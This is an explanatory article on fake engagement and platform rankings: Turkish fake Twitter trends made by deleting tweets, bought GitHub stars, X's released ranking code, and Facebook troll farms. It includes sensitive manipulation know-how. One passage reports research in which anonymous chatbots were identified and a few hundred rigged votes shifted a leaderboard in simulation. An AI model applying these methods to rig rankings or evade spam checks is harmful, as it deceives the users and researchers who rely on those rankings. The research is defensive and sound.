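A newer experiment on Reddit suggests that not every planted signal spreads. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) had apparent human and bot accounts give users symbolic awards. Some awards came with praise for the recipient's logic, sensitivity or integrity, and others were said to be from a random draw. The awards did not make recipients more active or increase their impact, and the lottery awards from bots could reduce both. Oda and colleagues studied what the recipients did next, not how Reddit ranked the posts that earned the awards, so this doesn't contradict the earlier finding about votes.

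## Observing rankings from outside: fake trends and other inflated counts

The researchers who added votes on Reddit knew which votes were fake because they had cast them. An outside observer has to infer which activity is fake from the traces it leaves, and usually can't be certain. Twitter's list of trending topics was an exception for several years, because the people who faked trends deleted their posts within minutes and Twitter's public data recorded the deletions.

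### Topics that trended after their posts were gone

Twitter's trends list showed which words and hashtags were popular at that moment, in one country or worldwide. Twitter updated it every five minutes from recent tweets. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, worked out how sellers in Turkey put customers' slogans on the list. Hundreds of accounts posted a slogan at almost the same time, along with a few random dictionary words, such as a set that translates as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The accounts deleted most of these tweets within ten minutes, but the slogan still trended.

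Anyone who clicked on the trend then found none of the fake tweets, so the customer could be the first to post under it. Deletion also let sellers use hijacked accounts without alerting the owners. To confirm this, the researchers set up a decoy account and gave its password to a free-follower service that fake trends had advertised. Over six months, the account posted and deleted 563 tweets containing slogans that were about to trend.

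Real people sometimes took up the topic afterwards. In September 2018, fake tweets put a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" on the trending list. It caused a national controversy, and several academic papers later attributed the hashtag to the Turkish public because their data didn't include the deleted tweets. A hashtag advertising a café also trended, but only the fake accounts tweeted about it.

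### How the researchers found the deleted tweets

The Internet Archive holds a 1% sample of all tweets, including notices of exactly when tweets were deleted. Twitter confirmed to Elmas and colleagues that users, not the company, made these deletions. The researchers matched the sample with a list of Turkish trends going back to July 2013.

They began by reading the first ten sampled tweets for each of 2,010 trends, and found the earliest attack in June 2015. They then labelled 4,255 trends from 2017 onwards, about a fifth of which had been attacked. From these labels they derived a rule that counts a trend as attacked if the sample contains at least four deleted tweets made of random words and users deleted more than 45% of all such tweets about it. Four tweets in a 1% sample correspond to roughly 400 on the whole platform.

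The rule agreed almost perfectly with labels that the researchers had set aside for testing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the people who labeled the data looked for the same pattern that the rule detects. But the pattern is so odd that it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for it.

Between June 2015 and September 2019, the rule identified 19,485 different fake trends and 108,682 accounts that took part. Some slogans trended on more than one day, and counting each day separately gives 32,895 fake trends. They made up 6.6% of all topics in Turkey's top 50.

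Fake trends made up a much larger share of the top of the list. In the summer of 2019, when the researchers recorded the rankings every five minutes, fake trends made up an average of 47.5% of the topics that reached Turkey's top five each day, and 26.7% of those that reached the top ten. The top-five share peaked at 68.4% on 19 June, four days before Istanbul reran its mayoral election. Many of the same slogans reached the worldwide list, where they averaged 13.7% of the top five and 19.7% of the top ten. These figures are lower bounds, since a 1% sample misses some attacks.

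The periods differ, but the contrast between 6.6% and 47.5% fits the earlier calculation in which rare purchases filled the top of a ranking.

### Whether the fake tweets caused the trends

Elmas and colleagues used the detailed rankings from 2019 to test whether the fake tweets created trends or only boosted topics that were already popular. They looked at what people had tweeted about each topic before it first appeared on the list. For 90.6% of the attacked trends, tweets that the accounts deleted the same day made up at least half of that earlier discussion. The researchers conclude that the attacks created these trends from scratch. Some of the earlier interest could still have been real, but the timing supports their conclusion. The typical attacked trend reached the list about five minutes after the tweets that preceded it, compared with 63 minutes for other trends.

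In 1,166 of 1,650 cases, or about 71%, the accounts had deleted all their sampled tweets before the slogan reached the list. Some tweets outside the sample may have survived. But if half of an attack's tweets had still been up, a sample of four would contain only deleted tweets about one time in 16, so chance can't explain a rate of 71%.

Twitter may have had some ability to recognise the fakes. It published an estimate of the number of tweets about each larger trend, and the median was 18,000 for attacked trends and 27,000 for others, even though the sample contained more surviving tweets about the attacked ones. Elmas and colleagues suggest that Twitter may have filtered out fake activity from these estimates. If so, it was excluding fake tweets from a published statistic while still counting them in the ranking. Nobody outside the company could confirm this, because they could not check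 how it produced the estimates.

### The proposed fix

Elmas and colleagues proposed that Twitter take deletions into account when it calculates trends, for example by heavily penalising a topic for each deleted tweet. But with a penalty, someone could push a rival's topic down the list by tweeting about it and deleting the tweets. Leaving deleted tweets out of the count would avoid this. The researchers think Reddit is probably resistant to the same trick, because it ranks posts by the votes that exist when it calculates the ranking.

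Neither version would catch fake tweets that stay up, but sellers who stopped deleting tweets would lose much of the protection deletion gives them. Users could report the tweets, and the owners of hijacked accounts would see what their accounts had posted.

The researchers told Twitter about the attacks in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter acknowledged the first report and said it would pass the second to the relevant team. The attacks were still going on in February 2021.

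### Why the evidence is unusually clear

An outsider can't show directly that a ranking is insensitive to authenticity, because no outsider can look up which reactions came from real people acting on their own interest. But anyone with the right data can check whether a tweet still exists. Elmas and colleagues could therefore show that slogans entered the list after their supporting tweets were gone, without establishing who ran any of the accounts.

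Whether a tweet still exists doesn't show whether it is authentic, since people delete sincere tweets and fake ones can stay up for years. A list of what people have just posted could even include deleted tweets by design. The omission matters here because sellers had built a business on it.

Twitter may still have screened its list for some signs of fakery. Some attacks failed, and several of those involved phone numbers or obscenities, which spam filters may have caught. The study covers only the national and worldwide lists, so it provides no evidence about personalised trends or the home feed, where a viewer's own history also affects the order.

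### What happened to the trends and the accounts

Elmas (2023), in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, extended the record to 2022. The totals rose to 29,271 fake trends and 212,916 accounts. The share of fake trends in Turkey's daily top five fell and recovered twice:

| Period | Average share of the top five |
|---|---|
| June to September 2019 | 47% |
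| 2020 | 21% |
| November 2020 | 11% |
| January to November 2021 | 30% |
| March 2022 | 10% |
| November 2022 | 20% |
| Early April 2023 | Between 9% and 35%, lowest at weekends |

Twitter purged the accounts used to fake trends in bulk at least six times from June 2018, either by removing them or by somehow stopping them from taking part. The purge in October and November 2021 stopped more than 10,000 accounts. The share of trends that were fake then dropped to 10%, but it had doubled a year after the purge. Sellers seem to have kept older accounts in reserve, since 65% of the surviving accounts were more than a year old at their first attack.

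Elmas checked 195,116 of the accounts in February 2023 and found that 59% still existed. Twitter had suspended 43,724, and another 36,733 had disappeared, perhaps because their operators had closed them. About 40% of accounts were gone whether Elmas had detected them in one attack or in more than 20.

Purges thus made Twitter's trends cleaner for some months, while a change to how trends are calculated would have applied to the replacement accounts too. The causes of the first decline are less certain. Elmas thinks Twitter may have begun to block the activity, and demand for fake trends may also have fallen during the pandemic lockdowns.

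In February 2023, about 200 accounts posted a slogan meaning "Elon Musk ruined Twitter" within one minute and then deleted their tweets. The slogan trended first in Turkey and eighth worldwide. The attacks were still going on that April, and by then Elmas had also seen them in Brazil and the United States.

Elmas's measurements of X's trends end in April 2023, and there seems to be no comparable public series after that, so it is unclear whether the trends list still counts deleted posts. The archive that supplied the deletion notices runs only to 2022. DiResta (2026) points out in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that platforms have also cut back researchers' access to data, which makes claims about online manipulation harder to investigate.

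### Stars on GitHub

GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and a star there is similar to a like on social media. Programmers use star counts to judge which projects are worth trying, so people buy stars. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) searched the site's public activity records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did almost nothing except give a star, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same times. They found six million suspected fake stars, with a sharp rise in 2024. Most of these stars promoted short-lived projects that contained malicious software.

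He and colleagues also estimated that projects with more fake stars gained somewhat more real ones over the next two months, but the effect was several times smaller than that of real stars and later turned negative. This is one of the few comparisons of fake and real reactions outside a laboratory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking. A programmer who sees a high count may add a star regardless of where GitHub ranks the project, and a team that buys stars may also be advertising in other ways that month.

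### Votes on language-model leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, reads responses from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model. The rating is supposed to reflect answer quality, but a vote from someone who recognises a favourite model and supports it however good its answer is looks the same as an honest vote.

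In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In their offline simulation of the site, roughly a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change the ranking. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) started from about 1.7 million real past votes and needed only hundreds of dishonest ones, fewer than one for every 1,700 real votes, to improve a model's position.

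Small numbers are enough because models ranked next to each other often have nearly equal ratings. Both results come from simulations, so they show that a weakness exists, not that anyone has exploited it. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on defences, which a real attacker would have to get past.

### Inflated views before the 2026 midterms

In September 2026, fake videos of celebrities attacking Democrats began to appear on X. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 of them, all with the CNN logo, collected by a group that tracks pro-Russian bots. According to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), Bloomberg reported the following month that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of such posts. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake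 celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both Democrats on congressional intelligence committees, also attributed the campaign to Russia.

A high view count could make a video look important to journalists and voters even if X's ranking ignored the fake views. The reports don't establish whether the fake views led X to show the videos to more people, and they could even have reduced the videos' reach. If a post has 50 likes from 1,000 real views, its like rate is 5%. Adding 99,000 bot views without likes would cut the rate to 0.05%, and a ranking that used this rate and counted every view would place the post lower. The inflated counts are therefore evidence of a campaign to look popular, but only weak evidence about how X ranks posts.

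### Uncertain labels and uncertain causes

Most observational studies use a classifier to identify fake activity, and the classifier can miss some of it or flag real activity by mistake. A careful seller whose accounts behave like ordinary users will go undetected. On GitHub, a lecturer who asks 200 students to star a course project could produce much the same pattern as bought stars.

For a ranking, it is better to label each action separately than to label whole accounts, because the same account can produce both fake and sincere activity. When Elmas and colleagues examined 1,031 of the accounts behind the fake trends, 486 appeared to belong to real people, who wrote original tweets and talked to other users. Some of these accounts supported the Turkish opposition in their visible tweets and praised President Erdoğan in deleted ones. The researchers contacted 13 owners and confirmed that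 someone else had partial control of their accounts. Some owners knew, but felt helpless or didn't think it mattered much. Labelling these accounts as bots would throw out the owners' sincere tweets and likes along with the fake activity.

Claims that fake activity has stopped have the same weakness. In October 2026, a story spread that Ukrainian strikes on data centres of Yandex, a Russian internet company, had silenced Russia's bots. DiResta found that the chart behind the story showed a real drop in automated internet traffic. But that category is much broader than propaganda accounts. Much of the other support for the story came from people's impressions of how social media felt.

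Cause and effect are just as easy to confuse. Suppose a bot operator tries to make fake accounts look like ordinary users by having them like the 100 most popular posts each day. Those posts will have more fake likes than others even if the ranking ignores the fake likes. An observer comparing posts would find that those with more fake likes also had more reach, and might conclude that the likes caused the reach.

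Knowing which came first helps, but fake activity can come before a rise in popularity without causing it. For example, a record company might buy likes for a song at nine in the morning, and a radio campaign that starts at noon might cause the surge in listeners. The Turkish trends are stronger evidence of causation because the gap was only about five minutes and because, in cases like the café, no other activity could have put the topic on the list.

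Experiments that add fake votes to randomly chosen posts, like the one on Reddit, avoid both kinds of uncertainty.

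## Released ranking code and company documents

The researchers who tracked fake trends could see slogans on Twitter's list after the tweets behind them were gone, but not how the company calculated the list. When Twitter released part of its ranking code in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (2026) quote that promise in *A Code-Level Audit of X* and examine how much of the system an outsider can inspect.

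X (formerly Twitter) has published several versions since then. None of the published scoring formulas has a term for whether reactions are real. X could still deal with fakes elsewhere, for example by filtering posts, hiding replies or leaving suspect accounts out of the training data, and much of that remains private.

### From thousands of inputs to one model

In the 2023 version, each feed started from about 1,500 candidate posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how a neural network called the Heavy Ranker predicted the viewer's reactions from several thousand inputs about the viewer, the author, the post and past engagement. Engineers designed many of these inputs by hand, including a reputation score for each account, and chose the weight of each predicted reaction, such as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter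 Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists other weights, including 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with and −369 for a report.

X published a different design in January 2026 and describes it in the readme file for the May release (X, 2026). One transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, predicts how the viewer will react to each candidate, based on what the viewer has liked, replied to and shared. X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". The final score is still a weighted sum of the predictions.

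| Release | What predicts the reactions | Weights public? | Important parts withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Neural network with several thousand inputs | Yes | Trained model, data, part of the visibility filter |
| September 2025 | Model on X's servers, with optional labels from its language model, Grok | No | Trained model, live settings, Grok's instructions |
| January 2026 | Transformer that uses the viewer's history | No | Trained model, training data |
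| May 2026 | The same design, with a small demonstration model | No | Full-size model |
| August 2026 | The same design, with about 60 predictions | Yes | Full-size model, instructions for the spam classifier |

X's 2023 score already multiplied its weights by predicted probabilities, and the main change since then was in the information used to make those predictions. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes a researcher who instead describes the 2023 score as a tally of actual likes and shares that X later replaced with predictions.

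That change could make bought likes less useful. If X has removed every input that records how often other users engaged with a post, buyers can no longer raise a post's score by inflating that rate.

### What the score adds up

The May readme lists 15 predictions. Eleven are for reactions that raise a post's score, such as liking, replying, sharing, watching a video or following the author. The other four are for reactions that lower it: marking the post as not interesting, muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. All 15 predict what the viewer will do next, and none concerns how many of the post's existing reactions came from real people.

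The August release added the parameters for weighting different signals, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose writer traced the code with the help of AI, counts about 60 predictions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234.

Suppose the model gives a viewer a 4% chance of liking a post, a 0.5% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. These three terms add up to

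$$0.5(0.04)+5(0.005)-234(0.0001)=0.020+0.025-0.0234=0.0216$$

A one-in-10,000 chance of a report nearly cancels the contribution from replies.

The weights apply to predicted reactions, not to reactions that have already happened, so some users were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. For the same reason, the weights can't be used to calculate how much exposure a fake like or reply will bring. The effect of a bought reply depends on how much it changes the model's predictions for real viewers.

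The negative terms could catch some fake engagement indirectly. If bought likes push a dull advertisement into people's feeds and they hide or report it, the model can learn to predict the same reaction from others. But viewers judge the post rather than its likes, so they have little reason to report a pleasant song whose first thousand likes came from a click farm.

### Changing the weights or the formula

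Li and Gao used the 2023 release to test whether different weights could compensate for the formula's omission of news sources' credibility. The formula also omits the authenticity of reactions, but they did not test that. They built a smaller version of X's ranker, trained it on tweets from the 2024 US election, and simulated how tweets would spread under different scoring rules.

Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement for links to low-credibility sites and 46% for links to mainstream news. A weighted sum lets likes and retweets make up for missing replies at a fixed rate. Li and Gao prove that any rule that lets reactions substitute for each other at fixed rates ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum, so a more complicated formula of this kind can't produce a ranking that new weights couldn't.

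In the simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility tweets relative to mainstream ones, and sometimes increased it. But a rule that lowered a tweet's score when the model predicted few replies moved exposure away from low-credibility tweets without reducing total engagement.

Low-credibility tweets received 22.1% of exposure in the simulation, close to their 20.6% share of actual views. But the model used 18 inputs instead of several thousand and did not retrain on the reactions it caused, so it can't show the long-term effect on X. The reply rule would be a poor defence against fake engagement because sellers offer comments as well as likes.

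### Where bought likes could still get in

X says it has removed every hand-made input, but like counts may still matter. The May readme also lists new components that fetch engagement counts for candidate posts, without explaining what the system does with them.

To give new authors a chance, the August code can lift one post to about 15th or 16th place in a feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has fewer than 1,000 views. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an optional mode chooses the post by estimating each candidate's like rate. If a post had three likes from 300 views, a rate of 1%, then thirty bought likes from accounts that each view it once would raise the rate to 10%, which could help it get chosen. X has this mode off by default and could screen the likes before using them.

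In the 2025 code, one component fetches a score for how well a post matches the viewer's interests, but only if the post has at least nine likes. Nine bought likes would meet that condition unless X had already removed them from the count. Bekavac and Mayer could not determine how much the score affects the ranking because it is one of many inputs to a model that X has not released.

Training data is the hardest route to check. The transformer learns from records of past behaviour, so bought likes can still influence its predictions, including through learned similarity. X could prevent much of this by leaving suspect accounts out of the training data, but the scoring code would look the same either way. Mohsen Foroughifar, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Engadget that the training data was one of the things he would most want to see.

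### Reputation scores and paid checkmarks

The older code does contain a measure related to authenticity. TweepCred is a reputation score based on PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. An account scores well if other accounts with high scores follow it. The code converts the raw PageRank value $r$ to a whole number between 0 and 100:

$$\text{reputation}=130+5.21\ln r$$

Under this formula, an account gains 12 points for each tenfold increase in PageRank. The code also lowers the scores of accounts that follow many others but have few followers, a pattern common among cheap fake accounts.

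Verified accounts start with the largest possible weight in the TweepCred calculation, so TweepCred is not symmetric in the sense that makes reputation systems vulnerable to copied networks. But it rates accounts, not individual likes. Bekavac and Mayer found that in the 2025 version, TweepCred scores reached the main feed only as an input to the ranking model. They found no way to tell how much the model relied on them.

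A reputation system that starts from verified accounts also depends on what verification means. Twitter's blue checkmark used to show that the company had confirmed who ran an account, but X now sells it with a subscription. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the checkmark implied that X had confirmed the account holder's identity when it required only payment.

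For a time, paying also bought reach directly. The code first released in 2023 multiplied the scores of posts from paying accounts by 4 when ranking them for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Other authors' posts could reach strangers only if someone in the viewer's own network had liked the post or followed the author, but paying accounts were exempt from this test. Fake accounts would find the test hard to pass because few real people follow them, so the exemption weakened a useful defence.

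The code that runs the 2025 feed no longer includes these advantages, but the model still receives the author's checkmark as an input. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether the checkmark raises or lowers a post's score.

### Spam filters and coordinated replies

X can also remove posts after scoring them. The 2025 code has a filter for posts that Grok labels as spam, but it is off by default and the code doesn't define spam. The May release added a system that checks content, including for spam. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that by August, X was applying 26 more checks to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow than to posts from accounts the viewer follows. One is a spam classifier that X has tuned to miss as little spam as possible, which causes more false alarms.

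Most of these filters judge the post. A genuine musician who buys likes for a good song could pass all of them.

The August code has one check that comes much closer to judging reactions, because it looks for coordinated replies. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, a blogger's close reading of this code, sets out the steps:

1. The system picks a reply to examine. The author of the original post must have at least 1,000 followers, and the reply must be at least two levels deep in the conversation. The system skips replies from government accounts and from accounts with high PageRank.
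2. A language model reads the conversation and marks the posts that look like coordinated spam.
3. Fixed rules discard the result unless the model has marked the newest reply and at least one other post. They also discard it if the original author has already replied to the person who wrote the newest reply.
4. If the result survives, the system sets the ranking scores of the marked replies to zero and normally adds a label that can limit who sees them.

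This is direct evidence that X has built a response to coordinated activity into its ranking of replies. The check does not cover coordinated replies to an author with 900 followers, although a separate spam check covers smaller accounts. A seller who had taken over a reputable account could also use that account without triggering the coordination check.

The system lowers the score of the replies but not of the post they were meant to promote, because X instructs the language model never to mark the original post. This protects authors whose rivals send them spam, but it leaves open whether the hidden replies still count in the original post's favour. They could still help the buyer if X keeps them in its training data.

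Alongside the August code, X released a tool that lets some users download the labels on their accounts and posts. According to Social Media Today, X wants people to be able to check for themselves whether it is limiting their reach. An author couldn't learn from the labels whether X had discounted the likes on a post. Some demotions would probably be missing from the labels too, since Onyx Digital Intelligence found that the code can set a reputable account's reply to zero without adding a label.

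### Why missing code proves little

Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 version backwards from the finished feed, following each decision to the component that made it. The repository has about 615,000 lines. They found 13 points where the running code depended on something X had not released, such as a model, a list or a live setting. The code named all 30 ranking weights but gave each a default value of zero, so a reader could see what X might reward but not what it did reward.

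The repository also contained old code that was no longer in use. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references in it to settings that no longer existed. One belonged to the rule that let paying accounts skip the test for reaching strangers. Someone who searched the files for that rule could easily have reported that it was still in force.

Safety code is especially likely to be missing from a release. In 2023, Twitter said it had removed part of its visibility filter, which can hide posts or lower their ranking, from the release because that part was not ready to share. In August 2026, X withheld the main instructions for its coordinated-spam classifier to keep people from using them to avoid detection. The concern is reasonable, since a seller who knew exactly what the classifier looked for could train writers to avoid it, but it gives X the most reason to withhold the code most relevant to authenticity.

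The August release includes a small model that outsiders can run. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* points out that the live system uses a larger model, and that nobody outside X can confirm the published code matches what X runs. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, criticized the January release more strongly in Engadget, saying it gave the false impression that outsiders could use it for auditing.

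Readers can still use published code to find errors in what a company says about itself. In August 2026, 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quoted Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing posts designed to anger them, and that X had responded by giving predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts. The published code seems to contain this change, but it adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes the weight 4 times as large, not 15 times.

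The releases support some confidence that X's published score has no term for authenticity and that several nearby components are meant to detect spam and coordination. They don't show whether a bought like raises a post's score on the live platform, which depends on the training data and on settings that X has not published.

### Real reactions to pages run by troll farms

Unlike released code, internal documents can show what a company measured on its live platform. In 2019, Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, wrote a report on pages run by troll farms, organisations that post provocative material under false identities. Karen Hao reported his findings in MIT Technology Review in September 2021. Werdmuller (2021) notes in *Troll farms reached 140 million Americans a month on Facebook* that the magazine also published the full report with employees' names removed. Allen later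 drew attention to the weights in Twitter's 2023 release, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*.

The network's Facebook pages reached 140 million Americans a month, 75% of whom followed none of them. The pages included Facebook's most popular ones for Christian and Black American content, and their operators in Eastern Europe relied mainly on copied posts.

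Allen argued that Facebook's ranking had given the pages their audience. Hao wrote, in a passage reproduced in Daily Kos' *Facebook and the Trolls* (2021), that the pages achieved their reach "not through user choice" but mainly because of the platform's design and an algorithm that favored engagement. Copying popular posts works well under such a system because the operator doesn't need to know what Christian readers in Ohio enjoy when earlier reactions have already shown which posts they like.

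The 75% figure is good evidence for this argument but doesn't settle it. Someone can see a page's post because a friend shared it, so the friend's choice plays a part along with the ranking. Monthly reach also counts a person who saw one post the same as a person who saw 200, so the figure shows how widely the material spread but not how much of it people saw.

A later study, *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), examined 49 networks that hid their identities for political or financial gain. They reached at least 37 million Facebook users, or 15% of the platform's active adult users in the United States. This figure is lower than Allen's but doesn't refute it, because the two cover different networks and periods. The difference suggests that estimates depend heavily on which pages researchers include.

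Allen complained in the report that Facebook had "not fundamentally changed the way our platform operates", as quoted in Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021). This implies that the remedy is to change the ranking itself, because removing one network would leave the same opportunity for the next group that copied popular posts. Facebook told MIT Technology Review that it had since set up teams and policies to deal with such networks.

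To solve this problem, a ranking system would need information about the source, such as whether its posts were original or who ran the page. Discounting fake likes would not have solved it, because many of the reactions were real.

### Fake reactions to a real president

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who worked on fake engagement at Facebook until 2020, told the Guardian in 2021 about the opposite case, a genuine page with many fake reactions. The page belonged to Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Honduras. In one six-week period in 2018, more than three-quarters of the users who liked his posts were not real people.

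The method relied on a gap in Facebook's rules. Facebook allows each person only one account, but one account can run many pages, which are meant for businesses, organisations and public figures. Someone can give a page an ordinary person's name and photograph and then use it to like and comment on posts. Zhang found that an administrator of Hernández's official page also ran hundreds of these pages posing as people.

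A check for fake accounts could easily miss this, because the account behind the pages might belong to a real person using their own name. The false identities were the pages themselves, so an auditor who looked only at accounts would see one administrator where readers saw hundreds of supporters.

Zhang reported the network in August 2018. Nearly a year later, in July 2019, Facebook announced that it had removed 181 accounts and 1,488 pages in Honduras. Zhang said the activity soon resumed, and that Facebook responded much faster to manipulation in wealthy countries or in cases likely to attract press attention.

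Facebook said it fundamentally disagreed with Zhang's description of its priorities. It said it had specialised teams working on abuse around the world and had taken down more than 100 networks of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. That total doesn't contradict the delay in Honduras. Zhang saw the internal discussions but chose which cases to make public, and Facebook, which has records of all its cases, has an interest in presenting them well.

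The dates and removals are firmer evidence than either side's view of the company's motives. They show that fake likes for a head of state continued for months after an employee had identified them. The published figures count the fake likes, but not how many more Hondurans saw Hernández's posts because of them.

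## How to test a deployed ranking system for the blind spot

A full test has to measure exposure and compare fake reactions with real ones. To learn how many more Hondurans saw President Hernández's posts because of the fake likes, Facebook would have had to compare those posts with similar posts that had no fake likes. Outsiders have done parts of such a test. NATO StratCom COE bought likes but measured how many the platforms removed rather than exposure, and the researchers who seeded votes on Reddit did not compare their votes with sincere ones.

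### Three groups of posts

The ideal test randomly assigns several hundred similar posts to three groups. Posts in the first group get no added reactions, those in the second get 100 extra reactions from real people who like them, and those in the third get 100 fake ones. The outcome is how many people the platform shows each post to, excluding anyone who supplied one of the added reactions.

Because the assignment is random, any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the added reactions. If posts with fake likes reach more people than posts with none, buying likes increases reach. If they reach as many people as posts with the same number of real likes, the ranking treats fake and real likes alike. The matched simulations by Li and colleagues made only the first comparison, against posts with no added activity.

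The real reactions are the hardest to arrange, because a like that a researcher asks for is directed and therefore not authentic. Researchers could instead block some of the likes that people give on their own. Volunteers could install a browser extension and use the platform as usual. When they liked one of the experiment's posts, the extension would let the like through only if the post belonged to the group with real reactions. Volunteers should see posts from all three groups equally often, because a view without a like can count against a post.

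Fake likes usually differ from real ones in more than sincerity. They may arrive in a burst, from accounts with no friends. If a platform shows posts to the friends of people who like them, real likes will bring more exposure partly because real people have friends. An experimenter could match the timing and the accounts, but that would remove the traces a ranking system might use to recognise fakes. Leaving purchased likes unaltered is better for testing whether a platform resists what sellers deliver. The result then applies only to that kind of purchase, and likes from a more careful seller might be more effective.

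The test should assign whole accounts, rather than individual posts, to groups. Likes on one post can raise the system's estimate of the author's other posts, including any in the control group.

### Measuring the discount

The results can be reduced to one number, relative sensitivity, which is the extra exposure per fake reaction divided by the extra exposure per real one:

$$\text{relative sensitivity}=\frac{(E_F-E_0)/n_F}{(E_R-E_0)/n_R}$$

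Here $E_0$ is the average number of views with no added reactions, $E_R$ is the average with $n_R$ real reactions added, and $E_F$ is the average with $n_F$ fake ones added. Suppose posts average 400 views with no added reactions, 900 with 100 real ones and 800 with 100 fake ones. The real reactions bring 500 extra views and the fake ones 400, so relative sensitivity is 400/500 = 0.8.

This measure is illustrative, not an industry standard, but it helps show what a discount achieves. At 0.8, post B's 900 bought likes would count as 720 real ones, and B would still beat post A by 1,320 to 1,000. A would rank above B only if the measure were below four-ninths. At 0.8, the publisher who could buy fake reactions at a fifth of the price of real ones would also keep buying them.

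Relative sensitivity can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If posts with fake reactions averaged only 300 views, it would be −0.2, meaning the platform penalised the posts instead of just ignoring the likes. It can also exceed 1, for example if the ranking rewards sudden bursts of activity. If real reactions hardly change exposure, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means little.

Counting views from the people and accounts that supplied the reactions would distort the result. Suppose a platform ignores fake likes completely, but its view count includes one view from each of the 100 fake accounts and each of the 100 real people. The averages would then be 400, 1,000 and 500, and relative sensitivity would appear to be 100/600, or about 0.17, instead of 0.

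### How many posts the test needs

Views vary enormously from post to post, so it is easier to compare their logarithms. Suppose the standard deviation of log exposure is 1.2, so that a post one standard deviation above the average gets about 3.3 times as many views as a typical post. Suppose also that the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 0.3, or about 35% more views. With a 5% two-sided significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, each group needs

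$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2(7.85)(1.2)^2}{(0.3)^2}\approx 251\ \text{posts}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the difference to detect.

The number of posts needed depends heavily on the question. In the example, fake reactions doubled a post's views, which about 47 posts per group would be enough to detect. Distinguishing 800 views from 900 would take about 1,630 per group. A small experiment could therefore show that bought likes work but leave it unclear whether the platform discounts them slightly or not at all. If each author's usual reach explains half of the variation in log exposure, accounting for it halves the required numbers.

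Buying 100 fake reactions for each of 251 posts would cost around €63, at about a quarter of a cent each, the average in NATO StratCom COE's 2025 purchases. Real reactions would be harder to get. If 1% of people who see a post like it, about 10,000 volunteers would have to see each post to supply 100 likes, twice as many people as took part in the seven-week experiment on X's feeds. An outsider would probably have to settle for ten likes per post, which would produce a smaller effect that is harder to detect.

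A platform could use its own users' likes and withhold a random selection of them from the ranking.

### When the number itself persuades people

A fake like can bring a post more views even if the ranking ignores it, because real people are influenced by a higher like count, as the seeded votes on the news site showed. Li and colleagues also distinguish the exposure an algorithm gives from the effect of visible popularity, and their simulation covers only the algorithm's exposure.

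A platform can separate the two by deciding independently whether the fake likes enter the score and whether viewers see them. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Viewers don't see the fake likes | Viewers see the fake likes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranking ignores them** | 400 views | 450 views |
| **Ranking counts them** | 700 views | 800 views |

The ranking alone adds 300 views and the visible like count alone adds 50. Together they add 400, because the ranking shows the larger like count to more people. If this platform stopped counting fake likes but kept displaying them, an outsider would measure 450 views and a relative sensitivity of 0.1, even though the ranking gave the fakes no weight.

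Outside testers have cruder options. If a platform lets authors hide like counts, testers can hide them on every post in the experiment. They can also measure how many people see a post in the first few minutes after the likes arrive, before many viewers have had time to react. The second method works only if the ranking responds quickly, and it would miss an effect that came through training data, which may take hours or days to reach the model.

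### Replaying old feeds

A platform can also test its ranker without adding fake reactions, because its records already contain plenty. Engineers take a set of old feeds, the posts that competed for each place, and the information the ranker had at the time. They delete the reactions the company has since judged fake, recompute the scores and note which posts move. Then they restore the data, delete the same number of real reactions from the same posts and rank everything again.

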